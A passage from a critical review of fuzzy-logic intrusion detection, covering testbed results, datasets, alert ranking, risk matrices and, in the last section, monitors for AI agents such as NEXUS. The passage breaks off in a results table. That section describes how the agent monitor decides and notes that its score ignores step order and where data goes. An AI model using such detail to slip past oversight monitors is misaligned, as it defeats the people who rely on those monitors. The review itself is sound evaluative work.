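Scripts generated the test traffic. The rule engine alone processed 48 hours of messages from one simulated campaign, and the full system processed 72 hours from four campaigns at once. The attacks included unauthorized remote control of a lamp, altered settings that made a lamp misreport its state, and bursts of data that might indicate theft.

Some of these attacks can be detected without grading. In one, the twin shows a lamp as on when it is off, and a crisp rule can catch this by comparing the reported state with the light sensor. In another, the lamp reports being off and the sensor measures little light. These readings are consistent, and they are suspicious only because the control logic should have switched the lamp on. Someone turning off the lights to show a film would produce the same readings, so a rule that flags them could have a high false alarm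 rate in a real office.

Holmes and colleagues modelled the campaigns on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and past operations, but their labels don't match the catalogue's. They describe campaign C0012 as Dragonfly 2.0, a series of intrusions into critical infrastructure, and C0025 as theft of data through the cloud. In MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, C0012 is Operation CuckooBees, an espionage campaign against technology and manufacturing companies, and C0025 is the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the timings, but the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle either historical operation.

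The technique they timed for C0012 is also missing from their own list of that campaign's attacks. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Monitor Process State* (2025) describes how to detect this technique, T0801. An intruder using it only reads values from devices, so the available signals are who sends the requests and how often. The request rate could be a matter of degree, but the sender is either on the list of approved servers or not.

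### Detection times

The results come down to four numbers:

| Campaign label | Rule engine alone | Rules plus fuzzy score | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0012 | 45.67 ms | 38.12 ms | 7.55 ms (16.5%) |
| C0025 | 52.34 ms | 41.08 ms | 11.26 ms (21.5%) |

Holmes and colleagues state that they ran every configuration three times, but they report only one timing per cell and none for the other two campaigns. Without the spread between runs, readers cannot tell whether 8 milliseconds is more than ordinary variation.

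Holmes and colleagues do not explain why an additional scorer would make the system faster. If the full system runs the same crisp rules, those rules should still take about 46 milliseconds on the first attack, and the fuzzy score can only bring the alarm forward by reaching its own cut-off sooner. It might do so on weaker evidence, as tighter crisp limits would, at the risk of more false alarms. The difference might also come from the order of the runs or from other work on the computer. Holmes and colleagues also do not define when the clock starts. Their table lists the rule engine's times under detection and the full system's times under carrying out a response plan, so the two columns may not measure the same step.

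Even if the gain is real, it matters little for the attacks that motivate fuzzy scoring. When an attacker shifts a sensor value slowly over an hour, 8 milliseconds of computation makes little difference. The useful measure would be the time from the first falsified reading to the alarm. If readings arrive once a second, catching the drift one reading earlier saves 1,000 milliseconds.

Updating the twin took an average of less than half a millisecond per device, in a sample of fewer than 100 messages. In a larger run of 56,940 messages per channel, the system took about 5 milliseconds to turn a device's message into a stored record, a delay that a lighting network can easily tolerate.

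The data do not support Holmes and colleagues' further conclusion that adding fuzzy inference "improves detection capability", especially for ambiguous attacks with several weak signals. Both set-ups caught both timed attacks, so there is no reported case of the fuzzy score detecting an attack that the crisp rules missed. The paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Holmes and colleagues had also planned to record how many alerts the rule engine raised, which would have given a rough indication of the false alarms, but they do not report that number.

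They also do not print the rules, the membership functions or the value of θ, so a reader cannot work out what the scorer would have done. They write that the code and data are public at the "Hybrid-Security Twin Project", but web searches for that name do not find a repository. *Cybersecurity automation* (Holmes, 2025), a doctoral thesis on a closely related framework, might contain the rules, but the university does not provide access to the text.

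Holmes and colleagues do acknowledge that the monitor depends on accurate telemetry and on a twin that closely matches the devices, and that small differences between the twin and the devices can distort its conclusions. They also acknowledge that its rules require complete and correct knowledge of the system, and that entirely new attacks may call for machine learning. The dependence on accurate telemetry is particularly serious for security, because an attacker who falsifies telemetry also falsifies the twin. The monitor can then detect the attack only if some other measurement contradicts the false one.

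### Fuzzy rules learned from normal packets

An older experiment reports the error rates that HySecTwin lacks. In 2011, Linda and colleagues, at the University of Idaho and Idaho National Laboratory, built a network monitor that learns fuzzy rules from harmless traffic and flags traffic that matches none of them. They designed it for the Tofino, a cheap security device that sits on the network just in front of a controller. With a 533-megahertz processor and 64 megabytes of memory, the Tofino couldn't store a long recording to analyse later, so the monitor had to learn from each packet as it arrived.

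It looks at a sliding window of 20 packets and computes eight features, such as the number of network addresses, the number of protocols, the average interval between packets and the average amount of data. Each position of the window becomes a point in eight dimensions. The monitor groups nearby points into clusters in three steps:

1. It finds the cluster whose centre is nearest to the new point.
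2. If the distance is within a fixed radius, the point joins the cluster. A centre c based on w earlier points moves to (w·c + x) ÷ (w + 1), where x is the new point. The monitor also updates the highest and lowest values that the cluster has seen for each feature.
3. If the distance is greater than the radius, the point starts a new cluster.

Suppose there is only one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and the radius is 0.01, the value Linda and colleagues chose. A cluster of nine points, ranging from 0.394 to 0.406, has its centre at 0.400. A new point at 0.405 joins it and moves the centre to 0.4005. A point at 0.430 is too far away and starts another cluster. The monitor can then discard both points, because it needs only the centres, counts and ranges.

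When training ends, each cluster becomes a fuzzy rule of the form "if every feature is close to this cluster's centre, then the traffic is normal". The membership functions are bell curves that peak at the centre. Their widths on the two sides differ, because each depends on how far the training data extended in that direction. With the published settings, the standard deviation on each side is twice the distance from the centre to the most extreme value there. A rule is as strong as its weakest condition, and the final score is the strength of the best-fitting rule:

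normality = max over rules of min over features of exp(−(x − m)² ÷ 2σ²),

where m is the centre and σ is the standard deviation on the relevant side. In the example, a window at 0.405 has a normality of 0.92 and one at 0.410 has 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.9, the second would raise an alarm.

This detector also has an exact crisp equivalent. A rule's weakest condition reaches 0.9 only if all its conditions do, and each bell curve reaches 0.9 only within a certain range, which is about 0.3945 to 0.4055 for the example cluster. The 71 fuzzy rules with a cut-off are therefore equivalent to 71 lists of ordinary upper and lower limits, and traffic is normal if it satisfies every limit in at least one list. The monitor's detections all result from clustering having found suitable limits. The bell curves add only a measure of how badly a window fits, which could help rank the alarms.

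The learned rules are also harder to read than hand-written ones. They have no words such as "raised" or "many", and 71 rules with eight conditions each contain 568 separate curves. An engineer could look up which rule came closest to accepting a window, but could hardly review the whole set the way Assilian corrected the steam engine's heater rules.

### Scans of a small controller

In the test system, a single industrial controller operated seven lights, six lighted buttons and a small fan, and read two temperature sensors. One laptop displayed the controller's state, a second recorded all the traffic, and a third acted as a compromised machine. Linda and colleagues used the third laptop to run Nmap and Nessus, two standard tools that scan a network for devices, open ports and known weaknesses.

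Training used 60,661 packets of normal traffic, including unusual but harmless events such as start-up and reconnection. It took about 12 seconds and produced the 71 rules. The test set had 11 recordings totalling 213,924 packets. The monitor missed none of the attack traffic and flagged an average of 0.9% of the normal traffic, ranging from 0.37% to 1.49% across recordings. The published table reverses the usual names. Its "false negatives" column gives the share of normal traffic that the monitor flagged, and its "false positives" column gives the share of attack traffic that it missed.

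Port scans are conspicuous, which makes the 100% detection rate less impressive. The controller normally exchanges the same few kinds of message with the same few machines, while a scanner tries many ports in quick succession. The simulated attacks did not include a subtler one, in which an intruder at the operator's computer sends a single valid command to stop the fan. All eight features describe traffic patterns rather than the content of commands, so this attack might look entirely normal.

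Linda and colleagues tried various window sizes, cluster radii and cut-offs and kept those that worked best on their experimental data, which apparently included the test recordings. With windows of two to six packets, the monitor raised more false alarms and missed about 4% of the attack traffic. They chose a window of 20 after seeing such results, so the final figures are better than an engineer should expect on a new network. They did not test a crisp detector on the same recordings, so the experiment shows that a fuzzy monitor can work on simple traffic but doesn't show that fuzziness helped.

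### Fuzzy rules for the alarm threshold

*Towards Resilient Critical Infrastructures* describes how the Idaho group then extended the sensor with type-2 fuzzy sets. An ordinary fuzzy set gives each value a single grade, while an interval type-2 set gives it a range of grades, which can represent disagreement over what a word means. If one engineer gives a 7% deviation a grade of 0.5 for "raised" and another gives it 0.7, the type-2 set can keep the whole interval from 0.5 to 0.7. The system still has to reduce such intervals to a single number before it can act.

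*Improving Cyber-Security of Smart Grid Systems via Anomaly Detection* (Linda, Manic and Vollmer, 2012) used type-2 fuzzy sets for a narrower purpose, setting a detection threshold, and compared the result with a simpler method. The testbed was a small energy network in Idaho Falls with a wind turbine, a solar station and wireless sensors. A separate clustering detector monitored each traffic stream and gave every window an anomaly score, with values near 1 indicating an intrusion. Six hand-written fuzzy rules set the threshold that this score had to exceed.

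The rules encode what the engineers knew about the network. Traffic normally flows at a steady rate and uses only a few protocols. If, for example, 20 packets arrive in an unusually short time, or if many protocols appear, the rules lower the threshold so that the detector flags traffic more readily. One rule reads "If Number of Protocols is High then Sensitivity Threshold is Low". Anybody who runs the network can judge whether that makes sense. Reading the rules also shows that the scheme is simpler than it appears, because "low" and "medium" always lead to the same conclusion for each feature, and no rule sets a medium threshold. A crisp version would need little more than one limit on how fast packets arrive and one on the number of protocols.

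After training on 100,000 normal packets, the system processed 200,000 packets of mixed traffic, again with scans by Nmap and Nessus as the attacks. On the second of three streams, the choice of threshold made a clear difference:

| Threshold on stream 2 | Normal traffic flagged | Attack traffic missed |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.3 | 0.1217% | 0.0275% |
| fixed at 0.6 | 0.1082% | 1.3753% |
| fixed at 0.9 | 0.1082% | 2.0079% |
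| set by fuzzy rules | 0.1116% | 0.0275% |

The fuzzy rules had the same miss rate as the fixed threshold of 0.3, so their false alarm rates can be compared directly. The fuzzy rules flagged about 112 of every 100,000 normal windows, and the fixed threshold flagged about 122. On the third stream, the fuzzy rules tied with the two higher thresholds. On the first stream, where every setting caught all the attacks, they flagged about 128 per 100,000, compared with 121 for a fixed threshold of 0.9.

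These results are modest evidence in favour of fuzzy rules. None of the three fixed thresholds was best on every stream, since 0.9 worked best on the first but missed 2% of the attack traffic on the second. The fuzzy rules came close to the best result on all three streams without separate tuning. But Linda and colleagues tried only three fixed thresholds, and one of about 0.4 might have done as well. They also didn't test a crisp rule that lowers the threshold whenever many protocols appear, which would have been the most informative comparison. Without it, the gain could come from the engineers' knowledge of the network instead of from grading. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of type-2 sets either, because no version used ordinary fuzzy sets.

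Another Idaho system monitored physical measurements, where slow drift is a greater concern. *FN-DFE* describes a monitor for a simulated hybrid energy plant that combines conventional limits, a self-organizing fuzzy detector and a neural network that predicts the next readings. The monitor identified intrusions significantly earlier than conventional threshold alarms did. Earlier detection is useful, but the improvement may come from the neural network, since a prediction can expose a reading that is within its limits but wrong for that moment.

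### How far testbed results carry

Testbeds are useful for answering practical questions. HySecTwin's timings show that a monitor can run rules and fuzzy scoring on live messages with little delay, and the Idaho sensor's training shows that a useful model of simple traffic can be compact. Unlike error rates, these results don't depend on how realistic the attacks are.

Crisp rules can also reach perfect detection when the testers choose the attacks. In *Securing Cyber–Physical Water Infrastructures*, López Rodríguez, Ortega Velázquez and Jara (2026) wrote rules for Snort 3, an engine that searches network traffic for known attack patterns. They based the rules on published weaknesses in water plants' equipment. When they tested the rules on more than 170,000 synthetic packets that reproduced such weaknesses, detection rose from 0% to 100%. Like the Idaho sensor's perfect score, this result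 shows that a detector works on the attacks its designers had in mind. López Rodríguez and colleagues note that such rules struggle with undocumented weaknesses, where advocates of fuzzy scoring expect it to do better. Testing that expectation would require attacks by people who had not seen the rules.

The number of attacks matters as well as their variety. A single scan produces thousands of packets, and a detector that detects the scan will flag most of them, so the flagged packets are not independent successes. If each of the 11 recordings in the 2011 test counted as one independent attack, detecting all 11 would show, at 95% confidence, only that the true miss rate is no higher than 24%. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks, at the same confidence level, takes about 300 independent attacks without a miss.

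Attacks are also far more common on a testbed than in a plant. Based on the 2011 error rates, attack traffic made up about 80% of the first recording and more than a third of the whole test set. As a result, more than 98% of the traffic that the monitor flagged was attack traffic. That share would fall to about 1% if only one packet in 10,000 belonged to an attack. On a network that carries 1,000 packets a minute, a false alarm rate of 0.9% means nearly 13,000 falsely flagged windows a day. The operator would see fewer separate alarms, because one odd packet stays in the window for 20 positions. But even if all the false flags came in runs of 20, there would be about 650 alarms a day.

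A testbed can't easily reproduce all the harmless events that happen in a plant, though it can make attacks as rare as they are in a plant by running for longer. In a plant, contractors connect laptops, staff replace failing sensors, and a software update changes how often a device reports. A monitor trained on normal traffic will flag any of these events that its training did not include. A controller with seven lights and a fan has few such events, so its false alarm rate is probably lower than a plant's would be.

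## Studies of recorded traffic and alerts

With recorded traffic, researchers can easily run a fuzzy monitor and a crisp one on the same labelled records and count the errors of each. Studies of fuzzy detection rarely do this. *Review of Fuzzy Methods Application in IIoT Security* (Krzysztoń, Mikołajewski and Prokopowicz, 2025) surveys work on industrial networks of sensors and controllers. Of the 37 studies in its tables, only eight list a false alarm rate or an equivalent among their measures. Most used synthetic data, and none used SWaT, a standard recording of attacks on a water treatment testbed. The tables also have no column for the baseline each detector was compared with. The reviewers conclude that fuzzy methods are valuable for security, but they add that many studies don't explain how they chose their membership functions, so nobody can repeat the experiments.

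Three other studies publish enough numbers to examine, though each leaves out something important.

### Rules written by experts

In *Attack detection system based on network traffic analysis*, Petliak, Klots and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,125 fuzzy rules that allow or block a network connection. The rules use five inputs: the destination address, the port, the protocol, the traffic rate and the packet size. One rule blocks a connection if the traffic rate is high and the packets are small, a pattern typical of attempts to flood a server. Another blocks any connection to a prohibited address, whatever the other inputs are.

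The system places all five of these inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 with overlapping terms, but grading can only matter for two of them. Traffic can be heavy to varying degrees, while an address is either on a blacklist or not, and the same goes for ports and protocols.

Petliak and colleagues report an accuracy (the share of all records classified correctly) of 94% to 96% on six public datasets. Their published counts also allow the two error rates to be worked out:

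| Dataset | Attacks among test records | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99 | 90.2% | 96.5% | 14.6% | 95.4% |
| NSL-KDD | 89.1% | 96.9% | 20.4% | 95.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.2% | 96.5% | 17.9% | 93.8% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 49.1% | 94.9% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 79.2% | 98.0% | 9.6% | 96.4% |
| SDN-Dataset | 52.9% | 95.5% | 5.4% | 95.1% |

On CIC-IDS2017, the system raised an alarm on 2,274 of 4,628 harmless records, or nearly half. These false alarms had little effect on its accuracy because attacks made up almost 95% of the test records. A monitor that flagged every record would have reached 94.8% accuracy, 0.1 points less than the system. The paper has a column for specificity, the share of harmless records that raise no alarm, but the formula used for it computes the overall error rate. The column lists 0.05 for CIC-IDS2017, but the correct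 specificity is 0.51.

The study has no crisp baseline, so it can't show what grading contributed. Petliak and colleagues also acknowledge that the system cannot detect attacks stretched over time. They consider this unimportant on public and campus networks, where connections are short, but detecting slow attacks is one of the main reasons people give for using fuzzy scores.

### Fuzzy rules against a decision tree

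In *Fuzzy Logic for Cybersecurity*, Iantorno and Beladda (2025) tested a fuzzy system on NSL-KDD against a crisp baseline, a decision tree, which amounts to a set of crisp rules learned from data. They also tested it against a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier. In their results, precision is the share of alarms that are real.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | False alarm rate (derived) |
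|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy system | 92.4% | 93.1% | 91.8% | about 7% |
| Support vector machine | 89.7% | 90.2% | 89.1% | about 10% |
| Decision tree | 87.6% | 88.3% | 86.9% | about 12% |

The false alarm rates aren't reported, but they can be calculated from the other three figures. On these numbers, the fuzzy system has lower rates of both kinds of error than the tree, as we would expect if grading helped.

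The result is hard to attribute to grading, though. Iantorno and Beladda list the membership functions for three features but not the rules that use them. They don't state whether the decision tree used the same features, or how they split the records between training and testing. One of the three features is the protocol, with the terms "low", "medium" and "high", although protocols such as TCP and UDP have no natural order. The results table also has a mistake in its column for the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that always lies between the two. The decision tree's F1 score should be 87.6%, but the table gives 84.2%. Most of the column seems to have shifted up by one row.

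A cleaner experiment would run two versions of the fuzzy system on the same records, with the same features and rules. The second version would replace each sloping membership function with a step at the point where neighbouring terms cross, so any difference in results would come from graded membership.

### Terms and rules learned from traffic

Petliak, Klots and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive fuzzy model for anomaly detection in iot network traffic*, dropped the expert-written rules and had a program learn both the terms and the rules. The model monitors traffic from networked devices such as cameras and household appliances. It works in four steps:

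1. A clustering method, fuzzy c-means, sorts the training values of each feature into five overlapping groups. These become the terms "normal", "moderately deviated", "suspicious", "anomalous" and "critical".
2. Each training record becomes a rule. If its packet rate is "suspicious" to degree 0.7 and "anomalous" to degree 0.3, the rule uses "suspicious", the better fit. The record's label supplies the conclusion.
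3. Where two rules have the same conditions but different conclusions, the program keeps the one with the greater weight. The weight is the product of the record's membership grades.
4. New traffic gets a score by Takagi and Sugeno's method, a weighted average of the rules' outputs. A score of 0.6 or more counts as an attack.

The model also deletes any rule that has not fired for 500 windows of 100 records each, and it recalculates the terms from recent traffic every 50 windows. This could help when a network changes for harmless reasons. But an attacker who changes the traffic gradually could also shift what the model treats as normal, and the published error counts don't measure this risk.

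On three datasets, the counts imply false alarm rates of 2.3%, 5.9% and 4.3%, with 1.0% to 1.4% of attacks missed. These rates would be a large improvement on the expert-written system, but the counts don't match the experiment as described. For IoTID20, Petliak and colleagues list 40,073 harmless records and set aside 30% of them, about 12,000, for testing, yet their results include about 105,000 harmless cases. For CICIoT2023, the results include 9.3 million harmless cases, but the data contains only 1.1 million.

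If the figures are roughly right, learning probably explains most of the performance. The rules come from labelled examples of the same attacks that appear in the test, and each rule records which term fits best, as a lookup table with crisp cells would. Such a table, built from the same records, would have been an easy baseline to add. The names of the terms can also mislead, because clustering groups values by size, not danger. A "critical" packet length may just come from a camera sending video.

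Tests on familiar attacks can greatly overstate how well a detector works. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested industrial detectors based on machine learning on attacks absent from their training data. For some types of attack, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. The adaptive fuzzy model was trained on examples of every attack type, so its results give little idea of how it would handle a new one.

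### Simple limits on industrial data

A fuzzy monitor for a plant should at least outperform a crisp monitor with well-chosen limits, which is harder than it may seem. *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* (Wolsing, Thiemt et al., 2022) tested several simple detectors on four industrial datasets. One records the lowest and highest value of each sensor during normal operation and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside that range. Another does the same for how fast a value changes. The simple detectors performed about as well as complex ones from earlier research, many of which use neural networks, and produced alarms that were easier to understand.

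The example plant shows why a range check can do so well. Its engineers set the pressure limit at 10%, but suppose the deviation never passed 5% during a month of normal operation. A range check based on that month would set the limit at 5% and flag the 7% reading that the original rule misses, without a second measurement or a membership function. It would still miss a falsified value within the usual range, and it might flag harmless yearly events that didn't occur during that month.

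The result from Wolsing and colleagues shows how strong the baseline for a fuzzy detector should be. They did not test fuzzy detectors, so we can't conclude from their result that range checks would beat one.

Later tests of other simple methods give broadly similar results. One of these methods, principal component analysis (PCA), learns which sensors normally move together, as when a tank's level rises after its inlet valve opens. It then reconstructs each new reading from those patterns, and the error shows how badly the reading fits. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) reports that scoring readings by this error beat recent neural networks on SWaT, on WADI (a recording from a water distribution testbed) and on a set of server measurements. Even scoring a reading by its distance to the nearest neighbour in the training data often came close to the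 best result.

*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) has more mixed results. One of its measures is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Method | SWaT, AUC | SWaT, F1 | WADI, AUC | WADI, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 92.1 | 34.8 | 84.9 | 32.8 |
| Convolutional network | 91.8 | 41.6 | 87.1 | 28.9 |
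| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 89.9 | 41.6 | 83.5 | 29.3 |

None of these methods is consistently best. On SWaT, PCA ranks readings about as well as the neural networks but has a lower F1 score, which depends on the cut-off. On WADI, PCA has a higher F1 score than the convolutional network but a lower AUC.

PCA's error also gives a graded score without fuzzy sets. Fuzzy rules would add wording that an operator can read.

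One weakness of crisp detectors does give a reason to use overlapping terms. According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, researchers at RWTH Aachen University found that detectors often have to convert continuous readings, such as a tank's level, into a few discrete labels, and that this is one reason they fall short of vendors' promises. A fuzzy system keeps more information at this step because its grades show how close a level is to the boundary. The kind of experiment described above, with slopes in one version and steps in the other, could test whether this catches more attacks.

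### Faults in the standard datasets

Some of the datasets in these studies are poor guides to how well a detector would work today. KDD Cup 99 comes from simulated traffic on a military network in 1998. It contains many duplicate records, mostly from floods, which are attacks that send the same message thousands of times. If copies of one record end up in both the training and the test data, a detector can succeed by memorizing it. And because floods fill most of the dataset, a detector that recognizes them gets a high score even if it misses every stolen password.

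NSL-KDD removes the duplicates but keeps the same traffic. Krzysztoń and colleagues describe the traffic patterns as outdated and not specific to networks of devices. Neither version includes network addresses, so it is unclear how Petliak and colleagues applied their rule about prohibited destinations to these records.

CIC-IDS2017 is newer and more varied. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days in a controlled environment, and it contains about 2.8 million traffic flows, 19.7% of them attacks. The institute ran different attacks on different days, so training data from the early days lacks some kinds of attack that occur later in the week, while a random sample of the whole week includes them all. Studies that split the data differently can therefore report very different results. Researchers later found wrongly labelled records and errors in how the software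 had grouped packets into flows. A difference of one or two percentage points between detectors may be due more to these errors than to the detectors.

As on testbeds, attacks are far more common in all these datasets than in live systems, so a false alarm rate that looks tolerable in a test could still overwhelm the staff who read the alerts.

### Ranking alerts by severity and reliability

With so many false alarms, the order in which staff read them matters a great deal. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, leaves detection to an existing system and ranks the alerts it produces. Each alert gets the score

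R = c + κσ log₁₀ h.

Here c is the severity of the attack, from 0 to 10. It combines a standard rating for that type of attack with the importance of the target. The uncertainty σ ranges from 10% of the severity for well-known attacks to 50% for new ones. The reliability h, between 0 and 1, is the lower of the detector's track record on that type of attack and its confidence in this alert. The second term is a penalty because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The organization sets the strength of this penalty with κ.

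Suppose a detector reports an attempt to smuggle commands into a customer database. The attack has a standard rating of 7.5, and the database counts as an important target, with a factor of 0.8, so c = 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.0. The attack type is well known, so σ = 0.6. The detector's record on such attacks gives h = 0.626. With κ = 1, the score is

6.0 + 0.6 × log₁₀ 0.626 = 6.0 − 0.12 = 5.88.

An equally severe attack of an unfamiliar type would have σ = 3.0, and Moran caps its reliability at 0.5, so it would score at most 5.10. A well-known attack with a severity of only 5.3 would score 5.29 and rank above it if the detector was reliable (h = 0.95). This ranking may suit staff overwhelmed by false alarms, but it pushes new kinds of attack down the list, and crisp rules are most likely to miss those. Setting κ to 0 removes the penalty and ranks alerts by severity alone.

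Moran describes each alert as a bell curve with centre c, width σ and height h, and calls that curve a fuzzy number. But the score uses only those three values. Unlike Mamdani inference, it involves no if-then rules, combined outline or centre of area, so the results provide little evidence about whether Mamdani rules would rank alerts well.

Moran tested the formula on alerts from CIC-IDS2017, using a measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain. Each alert has a relevance, rel, and an alert in position i of the list contributes

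(2^rel − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1).

The measure adds up these contributions and divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfectly ordered list scores 1. For two alerts with relevances of 5 and 4, the right order gives 31 + 9.5 = 40.5. The wrong order gives 15 + 19.6 = 34.6, so it scores 34.6 / 40.5 = 0.85.

Moran ran the test with two detectors. The good one caught 78% of attacks in the validation data. The degraded one used only a few features of the traffic and caught 11%.

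| Ranking method | Good detector, top 10 | Good detector, top 500 | Degraded detector, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 0.9534 | 0.9970 | 1.0000 |
| Detector's confidence alone | 0.5858 | 0.5858 | 0.0040 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.9534 | 0.9970 | 0.8215 |
| Moran's score (κ = 1) | 1.0000 | 0.9974 | 0.9963 |

Moran emphasizes the result with the degraded detector, 0.9963 against 0.8215 for the equal mix. With the good detector, the three methods that use severity are nearly level. However, ranking by severity alone scored 1.0000 with the degraded detector, so the penalty for uncertainty and low reliability made the order slightly worse. The equal mix did badly because it gave half its weight to a confidence value that had become useless.

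The way the measure is defined also favours the formula. Moran defines the relevance of a real attack as its severity minus its uncertainty, c − σ, and that of a false alarm as 0. The score is the severity minus a multiple of the same uncertainty, so it equals the relevance of a real attack if h is 0.1 and κ is 1. A fairer measure would use something the formula doesn't contain, such as the damage each attack did or how experienced analysts would rank the alerts.

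The perfect result for severity alone is also suspicious. More than 40% of the degraded detector's alarms on validation data were false, so the severity values must have separated real attacks from false alarms to put only real attacks at the top. The detector estimates only how probable an attack is, so Moran most likely took the type of attack from the dataset's labels. Those labels are not available in live use, where a false alarm can look as severe as a real attack.

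Another of Moran's tests supports the same conclusion. Adding random noise to the detector's confidence improved the result for Moran's score by 1.9%, when it should have made the ranking worse. Better information about reliability apparently does little to improve results on this measure, although the formula was designed to use that information.

The formula gives an organization a simple way to adjust its priorities. One alert in the test, a denial-of-service attack with a reliability of 0.38, moved from position 9,467 to 24,463 and then to 41,807 as κ rose from 0 to 1 to 2. Three numbers are enough to explain the move. In practice the change would make no difference for this alert, because Moran estimates that most analysts review 5 to 15 alerts in a session.

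### Fuzzy scores and risk matrices

Organizations also rank threats before any attack happens, often with a risk matrix. Someone rates each threat's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings to get a risk score of up to 25. *AI-enhanced Cybersecurity Risk Assessment with Multi-Fuzzy Inference* (Natsheh and Tabook, 2025) replaces this multiplication with three small fuzzy systems. One scores general threats such as viruses, another scores weaknesses in access control such as poor passwords, and the third combines the two scores.

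They compared both methods with the judgement of nine security professionals in three invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Experts | Fuzzy score | Matrix score | 5 × √(matrix score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, continuous attacks | 21.16 | 21.15 | 18.49 | 21.50 |
| Serious, frequent attacks | 15.10 | 15.65 | 7.07 | 13.29 |
| Minor, few attacks | 7.84 | 8.12 | 1.67 | 6.46 |

The fuzzy score is much closer to the experts' scores, and Natsheh and Tabook report that it reduces the error by 90% to 99%. But the matrix scores aren't crisp, because Natsheh and Tabook multiplied decimals such as 4.8 and 4.0, whereas a true 5 by 5 matrix accepts only whole numbers. Both methods are graded, so the comparison can't show the value of grading.

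Most of the gap comes from the scale. Multiplication pushes middling scores down, so a threat rated 3 out of 5 on both counts gets 9 out of 25, which looks low. Taking the square root of this fraction and multiplying by 5 corrects the problem, as the last column of the table shows. This removes about four fifths of the average error without any fuzzy rules. The fuzzy system is still closer to the experts, but some of its advantage comes from where its designers placed the terms, because its rules already assign "medium" to middling threats.

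The three scenarios are also a weak test of ranking, because Natsheh and Tabook gave them separate ranges of impact and likelihood (3.5 to 5.0, 1.8 to 3.4, and 0.5 to 1.7). Any sensible score would put them in the right order, and both methods did. Ranking is difficult when threats are close together, and the three averages were too far apart to test that. Agreement with experts isn't evidence that the scores predict harm. Testing that would require scoring the threats facing real organizations and recording which ones later led to losses.

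The scores for individual threats offer a harder test, and the fuzzy system does badly on it. In the catastrophic scenario, four threats have the same likelihood, 4.9, and differ only in impact:

| Threat | Impact | Matrix score | Fuzzy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol design errors | 3.9 | 19.11 | 22.0 |
| Unauthorized software or hardware | 4.1 | 20.09 | 21.8 |
| Logic bomb | 4.5 | 22.05 | 21.7 |
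| Viruses in attachments | 4.8 | 23.52 | 21.9 |

The threat with the lowest impact gets the highest fuzzy score. The differences are small, but a risk score should never fall when the impact rises and the likelihood stays the same. Natsheh and Tabook present the high score for protocol design errors as a strength and attribute it to old code combined with frequent attacks. However, the system takes only impact and likelihood as inputs, so the reversed order must come from the shapes of the fuzzy sets and the way the system combines them.

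## Benchmark tests of monitors for AI agents

Two searches of preprints found no experiment that tested Mamdani inference on the action logs of AI agents, although a wider search might find one. The nearest match was a pipeline by Mortezaagha and Rahgozar that combines Mamdani rules with a language model's judgement, but it screens medical papers rather than agents' actions.

Researchers have tested other kinds of graded scores on agents, though, using benchmarks of actions labelled as safe or unsafe. Some tests compare crisp rules with and without a score on the same actions. Others include an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether an agent's action is safe. Industrial monitors are rarely compared with one.

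### A score that chooses the response

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its monitor reads an agent's plan before any tool runs. The plan lists each step's tool, arguments, required permissions and estimated cost, and marks steps that are irreversible or involve sensitive data. The monitor then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision.

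Nine crisp rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions, network access, overspending and unusually broad requests. Each violation is rated low, medium, high or critical. A separate check searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses, and adds what it finds to the list of violations.

The graded part is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of features into a number between 0 and 1:

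ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁φ₁ + … + w₉φ₉)).

The constant b and the weights w come from labelled plans. The features φ are:

- the number of steps
- whether any step is irreversible
- the numbers of file, database and network steps (three features)
- whether any step touches sensitive data
- the total estimated cost
- the number of different kinds of tool
- whether any step deletes something

A plan that reads a file, queries a customer table and posts the result online has three steps, one of each kind, and involves sensitive data. The features don't include the order of the steps or where the data goes, so neither affects the score.

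Hossain and colleagues also calibrate the score so that it can be read as the probability that a plan is unsafe. On the test plans, calibration cut the average gap between the score and the actual share of unsafe plans from 8.5 to 1.3 percentage points. None of the fuzzy scores described so far is calibrated this way. However, the calibration holds only where unsafe plans are as common as in the benchmark, where 103 of the 128 test plans are unsafe. In the benchmark, a plan that scores 0.75 is slightly less likely to be unsafe than the average plan. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe, the same plan would have about a 0.007% probability of being unsafe by Bayes' formula.

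The monitor goes through these conditions from the top and stops at the first that applies:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | block |
| One critical violation, score of 0.75 or more | block |
| One critical violation, score below 0.75 | ask for confirmation |
| Any high violation | ask for confirmation |
| Any medium violation | send back for revision |
| Score of 0.70 or more | ask for confirmation |
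| None of the above | allow |

The score therefore matters in only two situations: when a plan has exactly one critical violation, and when it has no violation above low.

Removing parts of the monitor shows what each contributes on the 128 test plans:

| Version | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans flagged | Correct response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 4.0% | 36.7% |
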